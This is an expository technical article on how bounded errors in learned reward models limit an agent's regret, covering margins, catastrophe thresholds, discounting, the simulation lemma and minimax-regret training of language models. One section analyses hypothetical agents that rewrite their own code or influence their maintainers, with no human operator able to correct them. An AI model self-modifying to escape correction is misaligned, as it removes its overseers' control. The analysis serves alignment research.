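The earlier policy that mixes all three answers has an average error of 0.573 − 0.585 = −0.012. Since every policy satisfies the same inequality, the three-part proof works for policies exactly as it does for single options. It also works for lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain. (For an agent that acts repeatedly, δ here has to bound the error on its total reward, and errors at single steps can add up.)

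Nothing in the inequality depends on the training data or on the reference policy. Optimisation can move a policy to answers that no human ever judged, and its expected reward will still be off by at most δ. For a policy that stays close to the reference policy, Wahi derives a stronger result. The average error changes by at most M times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is at most

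M × √(KL/2),

where KL is the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. At 0.02 nats, the unit of KL divergence used here, the change is at most a tenth of M. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the change can't exceed M even if the KL divergence is enormous.

A policy that moves further from the reference policy can have a smaller average error. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference policy gives three outputs equal probability, and the learned reward overrates only the second, by 1, so the average error is 0.33. A policy that shifts towards the first output, at a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference policy, lowers the average error to 0.15. The error rises to 0.40 under a policy that shifts towards the second output, even though its KL divergence is only 0.013.

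The step from options to lotteries assumes that the true value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. People often don't choose that way. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most participants preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so nobody who maximises an expected value can have both preferences.

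Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, show that small inconsistencies of this kind have limited effects. A person's rating of a lottery is the chance of winning the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that they find equally attractive. For someone who maximises expected utility, the rating of a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their ratings. If the rating is always within ε of that average, then some expected-utility function is within (k − 1)ε of the person's ratings on every lottery with k possible prizes, provided the ratings and the function both run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.02 and lotteries over two prizes, the uniform bound is 0.02, so the person rates the lottery that maximises the expected-utility function at most 0.04 below their highest-rated option.

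The proof also requires the probabilities to be right, because J and Ĵ average over the same distribution of outcomes. Kadane and Chuang show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose someone must guess a number, their loss is the square of the error, and they believe that the number averages 0. If there is in fact an extra one-in-a-million chance that the number is a million, the best guess is about 1, and guessing 0 instead adds about 1 to the average loss. The extra loss is the same if the chance is one in a billion and the number is a billion, so a smaller error in the probabilities doesn't always mean a smaller loss. This can't happen when losses are bounded and vary continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly over decisions. A comment on Langlois's post makes the related point that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary.

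### What a margin certifies

The margin between two options, a and b, is the difference in their learned rewards. The true difference is the margin minus the difference in errors. Each error is at most δ in size, so the true difference is within 2δ of the margin. If a leads b by more than 2δ under the learned reward, a is certainly better under the true reward.

If the learned reward scores a above b by a margin m < 2δ, the uniform bound does not determine which is better. The learned reward might be exactly right, in which case a is better by m, but the bound also allows it to overrate a by δ and underrate b by δ, in which case b is better by 2δ − m.

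A developer who knows only the learned rewards and δ = 0.08 can conclude the following about the three answers:

| Comparison | Margin | What follows about the true difference | Actual true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.46 | B is better by at least 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A over C | 0.37 | A is better by at least 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B over A | 0.09 | Anything from −0.07 to 0.25 | −0.05 |

Of A and C, only A can be the best answer. Knowing the error width wouldn't settle the order of A and B either, since 0.09 is also less than 0.14.

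The scores do tighten the limit on regret. If B is not the best answer, A is, and A is better by at most 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. In general, once the learned rewards are in hand, the regret is at most 2δ minus the winner's lead over the runner-up, or 0 if that lead is larger than 2δ. A tie gives the full 2δ. (Whether to randomise between near-ties is a separate question.)

Zhu and colleagues build a decision rule on the same inequality. An agent has a reference policy π₀ and a candidate π₁ that looks better under its learned model. Each policy has its own error allowance, ε(π₀) and ε(π₁), and

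J(π₁) − J(π₀) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) − ε(π₁) − ε(π₀).

If the right-hand side is positive, the agent can switch to the candidate. When the agent estimates the predicted advantage from a limited number of simulated runs, the rule also subtracts an allowance for sampling error. If what remains isn't positive, the agent collects more evidence about the comparison instead of concluding that the candidate is worse. An arbitrarily small error can reverse a near-tie, so whether an agent can trust a comparison depends on the size of the error relative to the predicted advantage, not on accuracy alone.

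On three benchmarks of tool use, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, had an average success rate of 63% on its own, 51% when it always relied on its world model, and 92% with their rule. This is decent evidence for demanding a margin before acting on a learned model, but it is little evidence about rewards learned from human judgements, because the world model predicts what actions lead to.

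### Thresholds and catastrophes

Suppose an answer is good enough if its true reward is at least T. With an error bound of δ, the answer is certain to be good enough if its learned reward is at least T + δ, and certain not to be if its learned reward is below T − δ. If the learned reward falls between these values, we can't tell from the bound whether the answer is good enough.

With a threshold of T = 0.60 and an error bound of δ = 0.08, an answer is certain to pass if its learned reward is at least 0.68. B passes with 0.71. A scores 0.62 and remains undecided, even though its true reward of 0.70 is higher than B's. C certainly fails with 0.25. The error width can't replace δ here because it ignores constant offsets, which can move a learned reward across the threshold.

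Comparisons with a safe option don't have this problem. Suppose the true reward of some safe option s exceeds that of every catastrophic option c by more than 2δ. Then

r̂(s) ≥ r*(s) − δ > r*(c) + δ ≥ r̂(c),

so a maximiser never picks a catastrophic option. If its search can fall short by η, the gap has to exceed 2δ + η.

This rules out options that are themselves catastrophic, but not gambles with a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe is worse than the safe option by at least G, and every other outcome is better than it by at most g. The chosen gamble's expected true reward is no more than 2δ below the safe option's, so its probability of catastrophe is at most (g + 2δ) / (G + g). With G = 10, g = 0.2 and δ = 0.08, this limit is 3.5%. Even with a perfect learned reward it would be 2%, because some gambles of this kind have a higher expected true reward than the safe option.

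The guarantee also holds only if the reward model's error is within δ on the catastrophic options. A model trained without examples of catastrophes could easily have a much larger error on one than on ordinary answers.

### Predicted preferences

Under a uniform bound, the difference in learned reward between two responses is off by at most 2δ. The Bradley–Terry curve, which turns that difference into a predicted preference, has a maximum slope of 1/4, where the two rewards are equal. The predicted probability is therefore off by at most 2δ/4 = δ/2, or M/4 in terms of the error width M.

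For A and B, the true rewards imply that 51.2% of people prefer A, and the learned rewards imply that 47.8% do. The error is just under 3.5 percentage points, which is within both the 4-point limit from δ and the 3.5-point limit from the width. Although the error is small, the learned rewards wrongly imply that most people prefer B.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the same limit on the slope to argue that reducing a reward model's mean squared error makes it more consistent with people's preferences. Inferring small reward errors from accurate preference predictions is risky, because reward differences of 6 and 16 both correspond to preference probabilities above 99.7%. A model can therefore predict preferences almost perfectly and still get a reward difference wrong by 10.

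### Only two kinds of error matter

Langlois, who considered uniform bounds unrealistic in many cases, also pointed out that the proof needs much less. Let π* be the good policy and π̂ the chosen one. The regret is at most 3ε if

- the learned reward underrates what π* does by at most ε on average,
- π̂ is within ε of π* under the learned reward, and
- the learned reward overrates what π̂ does by at most ε on average.

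Underrating an option that the good policy never takes is harmless. If the learned reward of C fell from 0.25 to −100, δ would rise from 0.08 to 100.2, but the developer would still choose B and lose 0.05. Overrating C is also harmless until its learned reward reaches 0.71, when the developer might choose it instead of B. Langlois concludes that, without more information, it is better for a learned reward to err on the low side.

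The good policy doesn't have to be optimal. With any other policy in the place of π*, the same three conditions limit how much worse than that policy the chosen one can be. Langlois suggests a human's policy, since people might be able to evaluate what they themselves do. He sketches a procedure, which he calls very flawed and offers only as an illustration:

1. Fit a reward function to scored human behaviour without underrating any of it.
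2. Find the policy that maximises this reward, and record what it does.
3. Add more human examples, then lower the reward of everything the policy did as far as possible without underrating the human examples.
4. Repeat from step 2.

If this ends with a policy that meets the three conditions closely, the policy will be about as good as the human or better.

The condition on overrating is the hard one to satisfy, because maximising the learned reward favours policies that it overrates. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyses this problem with the same three-part split, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the agent has tried each once and seen its reward with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, so an agent that picks the action with the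 highest estimate overrates it by about that much.

The remedy in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* is to give each option its own error allowance Γ(a), large where data are scarce, and to maximise r̂(a) − Γ(a). If the allowances are large enough everywhere, then for a single choice

r*(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ r*(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The regret is at most twice the allowance on the best option, however large the errors on the other options. For example, suppose the rare answer D has a true reward of 0.05 and a learned reward of 0.95, and each allowance equals the size of the actual error. The lowered scores are then 0.54 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. The developer picks B, with a regret of 0.05. Maximising the learned reward would have led to D, with a regret of 0.65. Subtracting a single uniform bound δ from every score would leave their order unchanged,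 so the developer would still pick D.

### A reward in slightly the wrong place

Langlois uses positions on a line to show which mistakes are dangerous. The true reward is 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. Consider two learned rewards:

| Position | True reward | First learned reward | Second learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
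| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first learned reward has the correct shape but is shifted by 0.001. This shift makes it wrong by 1 at both 0.999 and 1, so δ is 1. An agent that maximises it goes to 0.999, where the true reward is 0.

The second learned reward has a much larger uniform error, 10, because of its score at position 2. The 2δ theorem would allow a regret of 20, yet an agent that maximises this reward goes to position 1 and has no regret. The one-sided conditions explain this, because the learned reward underrates the best position by only 0.001 and doesn't overrate the position the agent chooses. The −10 is an underestimate at a position neither policy visits.

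The displacement causes such a large loss because the true reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. If the true reward instead fell off gradually as 1 − |s − 1|, moving its peak to 0.999 would change it by at most 0.001 at any position. The agent would still stop at 0.999 but lose only 0.001.

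## How the error accumulates over many steps

The 2δ limit applies to an agent that acts repeatedly, as long as δ bounds the error in the quantity the agent maximises. A learned reward often scores each step separately, and the limit then depends on how the agent combines those scores.

### Four versions of the guarantee

When a reward model scores only the finished answer, its error enters the total reward once, even if the language model produced a thousand tokens. The regret is therefore at most 2δ for an answer of any length.

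If the reward function instead scores each of H steps with an error of at most δ, its estimate of a policy's total reward is off by at most δH. By the same proof as for a single choice, regret is at most 2δH. The average regret per step is therefore still at most 2δ.

Agents without a fixed end usually maximise a discounted total, in which a reward k steps from now counts for γ^k of its value. The error on that total is at most

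δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ).

If S is the sum δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, then everything after the first term is γS. So S = δ + γS, which gives S = δ/(1 − γ). Regret is at most twice this sum, or 2δ/(1 − γ).

| What the agent maximises | Largest error for any policy | Limit on regret | With δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole sequence | δ | 2δ | 0.02 |
| Total over H steps | δH | 2δH | 2 for H = 100 |
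| Discounted total | δ/(1 − γ) | 2δ/(1 − γ) | 2 for γ = 0.99 |
| Average per step | δ | 2δ | 0.02 |

These limits allow for the worst case, in which the errors all count against the best policy and in favour of the chosen one. Errors can also cancel, as they do under shaping. A direct bound on the error in the total reward is therefore preferable when one is available.

A constant offset in the learned reward doesn't affect a single choice, but over many steps it can change which policy scores highest if policies run for different numbers of steps. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps for a total true reward of 1, or wander for 200 steps and earn nothing. If the learned reward is 0.01 too high at every step, finishing scores 1.1 and wandering scores 2, so the agent wanders.

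### Slightly wrong utilities

Tětek and colleagues prove the discounted version for their utility functions, which assign a reward between 0 and 1 to the whole history so far at each step. They first use the series above to show that the agent's estimate of any policy's future value is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), whatever the history. They then repeat the single-choice proof at every history. If all value estimates are within v of the truth, an agent that maximises them is a 2v-optimiser, meaning that in any situation its expected future value is at most 2v below the best available.

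With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, v is 1 and the loss is at most 2. Any agent can earn a discounted total of at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The limit is tight. Suppose one action always has a true reward of 1, another always has 0.98, and the learned reward is 0.99 for both. An agent that breaks every tie in favor of the second action loses 0.02 at each step, for a total of exactly 2.

Random errors mostly cancel over a long run if the policy is fixed. If each step's error is independently +0.01 or −0.01, the discounted total has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with a worst case of 1. But maximising the learned reward favours actions whose learned reward is too high, just as in a single choice.

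Tětek and colleagues show this with the same two actions. They set each learned reward at random to 0.01 above or below the true reward, capped at 1. The better action then scores 0.99 or 1, and the worse one 0.97 or 0.99. The two tie at 0.99 a quarter of the time. If the agent takes the worse action whenever they tie, it loses an average of 0.005 per step, or 0.5 in total. In general, the expected loss is δ/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case. The calculation treats each step as a separate choice and describes only this environment. For example, if all actions had the same true reward, random errors would cause no loss.

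### When a loss of 2 is large

Both the guaranteed limit and the largest conceivable total contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is always a share 2δ of that total. A longer horizon doesn't raise this share. However, many tasks offer far less than the largest conceivable total. Take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 again, with a task that pays only once:

| Option | True rewards | True total | Learned rewards | Learned total |
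|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 1, then 0 forever | 1 | 0.99, then 0 forever | 0.99 |
| Do nothing | 0 forever | 0 | 0.01 forever | 1 |

The agent does nothing and earns none of the task's reward, even though the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01. This is another form of the sparse-reward problem. Here the learned reward peaks in the right place, but tiny errors elsewhere add up to more than the peak because they recur forever.

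Discounting can also make a complete failure look small. Singh and Yee (1994) warn about this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, for tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1 and lies 100 steps away, and γ is 0.9, its discounted value at the start is less than 0.00003. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has almost no regret. A developer who cares about reaching the goal has to account for this when choosing the rewards and the discount factor.

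### Errors about what actions lead to

So far the agent has known what its actions lead to. Reinforcement learning theory usually treats errors in rewards together with errors in transition probabilities, and the classic result about both is the simulation lemma. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma along with an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, builds a model of the parts it has visited often, and plans within that model. By the lemma, a policy's return in the model is close to its return in the real environment if the model's rewards and transition probabilities are accurate enough.

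Errors in the rewards are easy to bound. If each reward is off by at most δ, then along any given path the total over T steps is off by at most Tδ, and the average by at most δ. Transition probabilities must be far more accurate. To keep a policy's average return within ε of the truth, the lemma requires rewards and transition probabilities to be accurate to (ε/(NTG))², up to a constant factor, where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. For 10 states, 100 steps, a largest return of 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the transition probabilities were exact, rewards accurate to 0.01 would be enough.

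Later versions of the lemma are less demanding. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard discounted form. If τ bounds the total variation distance between the learned and true transition probabilities at every step, a policy's value is off by at most

δ/(1 − γ) + γτ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and reward and transition errors both at 0.01, the reward error contributes 1 to the error bound and the transition error contributes 99. The transition error contributes more because a wrong transition can put the agent in a different state, after which every later reward may also differ, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

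The second term is an overestimate. The standard proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at each step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and actual distributions over states still overlap. At least a share (1 − τ)^t of the probability remains in common after t steps, which is 37% after 100 steps here. Their limit on the value error is

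1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − τ)),

or about 50 instead of 100. They also construct an example that reaches it. In reality, one state pays 1 forever. In the model, it pays 0.99 and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing, so the value is 49.75 instead of 100.

If the transitions are exact, both formulas reduce to δ/(1 − γ), so the refinement doesn't improve the limit for reward errors. Since the loss from choosing the wrong policy can be twice the value error, even the refined limit guarantees nothing when the reward and transition errors are both 0.01.

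### Errors in estimated values

Many algorithms directly estimate the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward that the best policy would earn from there. An agent that acts greedily on these estimates adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted estimated value of the next state, then takes the action with the highest sum.

Suppose every estimate is within α of the true value. Singh and Yee prove that the greedy agent loses at most

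2γα / (1 − γ).

The estimated value can be too low by α for the state that the best action leads to, and too high by α for the state that another action leads to. Both errors are discounted by γ because they concern the next state, so the agent loses at most 2γα in a single choice. It can then make the same mistake from the next state. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2γα + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γα/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee credit the result to a 1987 book by Dimitri Bertsekas, whose version was looser by a factor of γ.

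Suppose an agent is in room A and γ is 0.99. Moving to room B earns 0.520, and so does every later step in B. Staying in A earns 0.501. The best policy leaves A at once, so both rooms have a true value of 52. The estimated values are 52.01 for A and 51.99 for B, so each is off by 0.01.

| Action | Reward now | Discounted estimate for the next room | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.501 | 0.99 × 52.01 = 51.4899 | 51.9909 |
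| Leave for B | 0.520 | 0.99 × 51.99 = 51.4701 | 51.9901 |

The agent stays. It faces the same comparison at every later step and stays each time, so it earns 50.1 in total instead of 52. The loss of 1.9 is close to the theorem's bound of 1.98 and is 190 times the error in the estimates.

A reward error of 0.01 can make the estimated values wrong by as much as 1, but it lowers the total reward the agent collects by at most 2. For arbitrary value errors of size 1, the limit on the loss is 198, which is more than the agent could ever collect. The limit is lower for a learned reward because an agent that plans perfectly with it follows a policy that would collect the estimated total if the learned reward were true. Arbitrary value estimates may not match the total for any policy, as in the example, where no policy collects 52.01 from room A.

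*Model approximation* (2024) compares two agents. The first plans entirely with a learned reward that is off by at most δ, and loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The second takes the values from that plan but uses the true reward for the immediate step. Although the second agent has better information, the general theorem about value errors gives it a larger bound of 2γδ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 2 and 198. *Model approximation* suggests that the general bound may be too loose here, and a direct argument confirms it. Replacing the learned reward with the true one for a single step changes each estimated value by at most δ. Both the best achievable value and the value the agent achieves are therefore within δ/(1 − γ) of the estimate, so the second agent also loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

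Singh and Yee also cover two related cases. If the agent's immediate rewards are also off by up to δ, the limit becomes (2γα + 2δ)/(1 − γ). If the agent estimates the value of each action directly, as in Q-learning, the limit is 2α/(1 − γ). This limit lacks the factor γ because the error now concerns the present choice instead of the next state.

Nobody can calculate α without knowing the true values, but a developer can recompute every estimate by looking one step ahead and see how much it changes. If no estimate changes by more than c, α is at most c/(1 − γ), and *Upper bounds on policy loss* derives a limit of 2γc/(1 − γ)² on the loss. In the two-room example, c is 0.0191, which gives a useless limit of 378. The check relies on whatever reward function the developer has, so if that reward is learned, the check can show that the agent solved its planning problem badly, but not that the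 reward was wrong.

### Agents that can change their own policy

A sufficiently capable agent might be able to modify itself by rewriting its code or by influencing the people who maintain it. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter showed in 2016 that being able to self-modify does not harm an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that are slightly imperfect. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step.

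A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function doesn't get worse over time. It always compares possible successors by the same learned utility, and a successor that pursued something else would score lower. Its expected future loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) at every step.

An agent with the right utility function that optimises imperfectly can deteriorate. Suppose its expected total at the start is within η of the best. A loss of x that begins at step t reduces this total by only γ^(t−1)x, because of discounting. The expected loss from step t onwards can therefore be as large as

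min(η/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 at step 1, 0.027 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches its maximum of 100 at step 918. The imperfect optimiser has a better guarantee than the agent whose utility function is off by 0.01 for roughly the first 530 steps, and a worse one after that. Heavier discounting weakens the guarantee faster. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose everything from step 67.

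Tětek and colleagues show that this can happen with a sequence of policies in which each policy chooses its successor. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 917 policies take an action worth 1, and all later ones take an action worth 0. The switch at step 918 lowers the discounted value from the start by just under 0.01, so the original agent still counts as nearly optimal.

The limit also applies only to the average over possible histories, so an unlikely event can cause a total loss much sooner. If an event with a one-in-10,000 chance makes the agent adopt a worthless policy after its first step, the agent loses 99 when the event occurs but only 0.0099 on average.

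The example of the 917 good steps doesn't require self-modification, because a fixed policy that counted its steps could behave the same way. A developer could rule that out by requiring the fixed policy to be within η of the best in every situation, not just at the start. This safeguard fails under self-modification because, even if the original policy satisfies the requirement everywhere, it is no longer in control by step 918, and its successors don't have to satisfy it.

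How worrying this is depends on why the agent discounts. If later rewards really matter less, the total loss is only η. If the developer cares about the long run and introduced discounting to make planning tractable, the later losses matter in full. Tětek and colleagues consider the second case likely. They claim only that the assumptions don't rule out such severe deterioration, not that it would happen in real agents.

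Those assumptions are strong. The agent can adopt any policy it can name, at any time. Self-modification has no direct effect on the world, and neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs depend on it. No human operator can correct the agent. The errors also have strict upper limits, whereas a more realistic model might allow rare large errors.

### Several errors at once

Tětek and colleagues combine these results for an agent that may have a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about what its actions lead to, and a discount factor that is lower than the correct one, and that may also optimise imperfectly. The limit on its expected loss is the sum of four terms:

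| Source of the loss | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility off by at most δ | 2δ/(1 − γ) | 2 for δ = 0.01 |
| Transition probabilities off by at most τ | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − τ)) | 99.5 for τ = 0.01 |
| Discount factor too low | Depends on both factors | About 87 for 0.9 instead of 0.99 |
| Optimisation within η of the best at the start | min(η/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 1.5 at step 501 for η = 0.01 |

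The examples use γ = 0.99 unless the table gives another value. If γ is at least 1/2, some agent loses at least an eighth of the combined limit, so no proof could lower that limit by more than a factor of eight. The transition probabilities would have to be accurate to 0.0001 to bring the belief term down to about 2, the same as the utility term.

The discounting term is large because a discount factor that is too low can reverse the agent's choice between earlier and later rewards. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

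A lower discount factor reduces the utility and belief terms, because errors accumulate over fewer effective steps, but it increases the impatience term. Tětek and colleagues point out that adjusting the agent's discount factor can therefore sometimes improve the overall guarantee. An agent with unreliable beliefs may do better in the worst case if it plans less far ahead than its developers would like.

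## Choosing when the size of the error is known

If a developer knows only that the error is at most δ, the true reward of each answer could lie anywhere between r̂ − δ and r̂ + δ. Choosing the answer with the highest learned reward keeps regret within 2δ. Decision theory offers two more cautious rules, to maximise the worst-case reward or to minimise the worst-case regret. Under a uniform bound, the first usually leads to the same choice as ignoring the error, while the second leads to a random choice between answers whose learned rewards are close.

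### Maximising the worst-case reward

The lowest true reward that the bound allows for an answer is r̂ − δ. With δ = 0.08, that is 0.54 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.17 for C. The order is unchanged, so the developer still picks B. Randomising doesn't help, because the true reward could be δ below the learned reward for all three answers at once. Every policy's worst-case reward is therefore its expected learned reward minus δ.

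This happens only because the bound is the same for every answer. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves that planning for the worst reward in a set of possible rewards is equivalent to planning with a penalty on the policy. The shape of the set determines the penalty. If the squared errors sum to at most δ², the penalty is δ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smaller for policies that spread probability across answers. If each error can separately be as large as δ, the penalty is δ times the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every policy.

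### When pessimism changes the choice

The worst case matters when one option has a known value. Suppose the developer could use a human-written answer with a true reward of 0.60. B is worth at least 0.63, so the developer should use B. If the human answer were worth 0.68, the worst-case rule would choose it over B, even though B might be worth as much as 0.79.

This rule can make the learned reward irrelevant. If rewards never exceed 1 and the human answer is worth 0.95, no machine answer can have a worst-case reward above 0.92, so the developer will use the human answer whatever the reward model's scores are. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that when data leave the effects of treatments uncertain, maximising worst-case welfare often leads to rules that ignore the data.

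Pessimism also changes the choice between policies that run for different numbers of steps. In the earlier example, an agent could finish a task in 10 steps or wander for 200. The learned reward was 0.01 too high at every step, which gave finishing a total of 1.1 and wandering a total of 2. Subtracting δ = 0.01 for each step leaves 1.0 for finishing and 0 for wandering, so the pessimistic agent finishes the task.

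A third case is a bound that varies by input. In *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024), Aditya Gopalan describes training ten reward models independently on the same standard preference dataset. The models often disagreed about a response, by amounts that varied with the input. Gopalan recommends keeping the language model from moving far in directions where the reward model is uncertain, which amounts to maximising a lower bound on the reward.

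Suppose the ten models' scores for A lie within 0.02 of their average, 0.62, and their scores for B lie within 0.15 of their average, 0.71. The lower bounds are 0.60 and 0.56, so the developer now picks A. But the spread of the scores reflects only the errors that differ between models. If all ten models overrated long answers by the same amount, the spread would not increase, and the lower bound for a long answer would be too high.

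### Minimising the worst-case regret

Economists face a similar choice when the data determine only a range for the effect of a policy, a situation they call partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively without knowing which would lead to better health. One can then ask how much better the rejected option might have been.

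Wang and colleagues derive the worst-case regret of any policy π when the developer knows only how large the reward error can be. For the uniform bound, the argument is short. Compare the policy with always giving one particular answer, i. The comparison looks worst for the policy if the true reward is δ above the learned reward for i and δ below it for every other answer. Always giving i then gains δ, while the policy gains δ only with probability π_i and loses δ otherwise. The difference between them therefore grows by

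δ − [δπ_i − δ(1 − π_i)] = 2δ(1 − π_i).

The worst-case regret is the largest such difference over all answers:

max over i of [r̂_i − Ĵ(π) + 2δ(1 − π_i)],

where Ĵ(π) is the policy's expected learned reward.

Now take two answers whose learned rewards differ by a margin g below 2δ, and let p be the probability of giving the one with the higher score. If the lower-scored answer is really better, it is better by at most 2δ − g, and the policy loses at most p(2δ − g). If the higher-scored answer is really better, its lead is at most 2δ + g, and the policy loses at most (1 − p)(2δ + g). Raising p increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal:

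p = 1/2 + g/(4δ), with a worst-case regret of δ − g²/(4δ).

C is too far behind to affect the choice. For B and A, g is 0.09 and δ is 0.08. The developer should give B with probability 0.78 and A with probability 0.22, which limits the regret to 0.055, compared with 0.07 for always giving B.

No rule can guarantee an average loss below about 0.055. Suppose A is better by 0.07 with probability 0.78, and B is better by 0.25 with probability 0.22. Always giving B then loses 0.78 × 0.07 on average, and always giving A loses 0.22 × 0.25. Both are about 0.055, and so is the average loss from any mixture of the two.

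The two cautious rules can disagree. In the choice between B and the human answer worth 0.68, maximising the worst-case reward favours the human answer. But the regret from choosing B is at most 0.05, while the regret from choosing the human answer can be as high as 0.11. A developer who wants to limit regret and has to pick one should pick B. A developer who can randomise should give B with probability 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.05), or about 0.69.

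### What randomising does and doesn't achieve

The limit of 0.055 applies to the regret averaged over the policy's random choice. If the policy draws A, the regret could be as high as 0.25. The average may be the right measure for a language model that answers many questions, but it is less reassuring for a single irreversible decision.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) explains that randomising protects against being predictably wrong, since there is often a possible state of the world in which a predictable choice is almost always the wrong one. But no adversary chooses the true reward. If the errors are as likely to favour A as B, B is better by 0.09 on average and the developer should always choose it. Randomising then lowers the expected reward by 0.22 × 0.09, or about 0.02. With the actual true rewards, where A is better by 0.05, the mixture has a regret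 of 0.039, compared with 0.05 for always choosing B.

Noise in the learned reward can make deliberate randomising unnecessary. A reward model depends on a random sample of comparisons, so another sample might have put A ahead of B. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* contains a rule that randomises only if the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data is large relative to the sampling noise. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) also finds that a decision maker can sometimes take the option that looks better even though the bounds don't settle which is better, provided the range of possible differences lies mostly on one side of zero. In the formula for p above, the learned rewards are fixed, so the formula gives some randomising for every margin below 2δ.

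### More than two close answers

If n answers have the same learned reward, the best policy gives each with probability 1/n, and its worst-case regret is 2δ(1 − 1/n). With δ = 0.08, that is 0.08 for two answers and 0.144 for ten, compared with 0.16 for always giving the same answer. Randomising therefore halves the worst-case regret when two answers are tied but hardly reduces it when hundreds are.

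When the scores differ, an answer can be within 2δ of the top and still get no probability. Suppose a fourth answer, E, had a learned reward of 0.60. B's probability would rise from 0.78 to 0.875, A's would fall to 0.125, and E would get none. The worst-case regret would be 0.061.

To see why, write the worst-case regret as 2δ − Ĵ(π) plus the largest value of r̂_i − 2δπ_i. Call that value the threat from answer i. Without E, moving probability from B to A is worthwhile until their threats are equal. With E present, the threat from A falls to 0.60 once A has a probability of 0.125, and E's threat is also 0.60. Reducing the largest threat further would mean giving more probability to both A and E. For each 0.01 reduction, the expected learned reward would fall by

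0.01 × (0.09 + 0.11) / 0.16 = 0.0125,

which is more than the reduction is worth.

Wang and colleagues give the general solution, which they compare to filling a container with water. As δ grows, a threshold falls and more answers receive probability, in order of their scores. The top answer gets the remaining probability. With only A, B and C, C receives probability only once δ exceeds 0.415. At δ = 1, the probabilities are 0.38 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.195 for C, and each approaches one third as δ grows further.

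### Training a language model this way

Wang and colleagues based a training method on worst-case regret and tested it on a language model. Their algorithm limits the sum of the absolute errors instead of the largest error, but the best policies have the same form under both limits. A limit of 0.16 on the sum gives the same policy as a uniform bound of 0.08.

When the limit is on the sum of the errors, maximising the worst-case reward does change the policy. The penalty is δ times the policy's largest probability, so the rule spreads probability without regard to which answer scored higher. If the errors on A, B and C may add up to 0.2, this rule gives A and B probability 0.5 each, while minimising worst-case regret gives A 0.275 and B 0.725. The researchers prove that if the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the policy that minimises worst-case regret earns at least as much true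 reward as the one that maximises worst-case reward.

A language model has too many possible responses to solve for their probabilities directly, so the algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds a bonus to their learned rewards. Ideally, the bonus would go to the response with the largest threat, meaning one that scores highly but the policy rarely gives. That response may not be in the sample, so the algorithm spreads the bonus over several responses. It also raises δ as the model moves away from the reference policy, where the learned reward is likely to be less accurate. The rest of training follows GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response with others to the same prompt.

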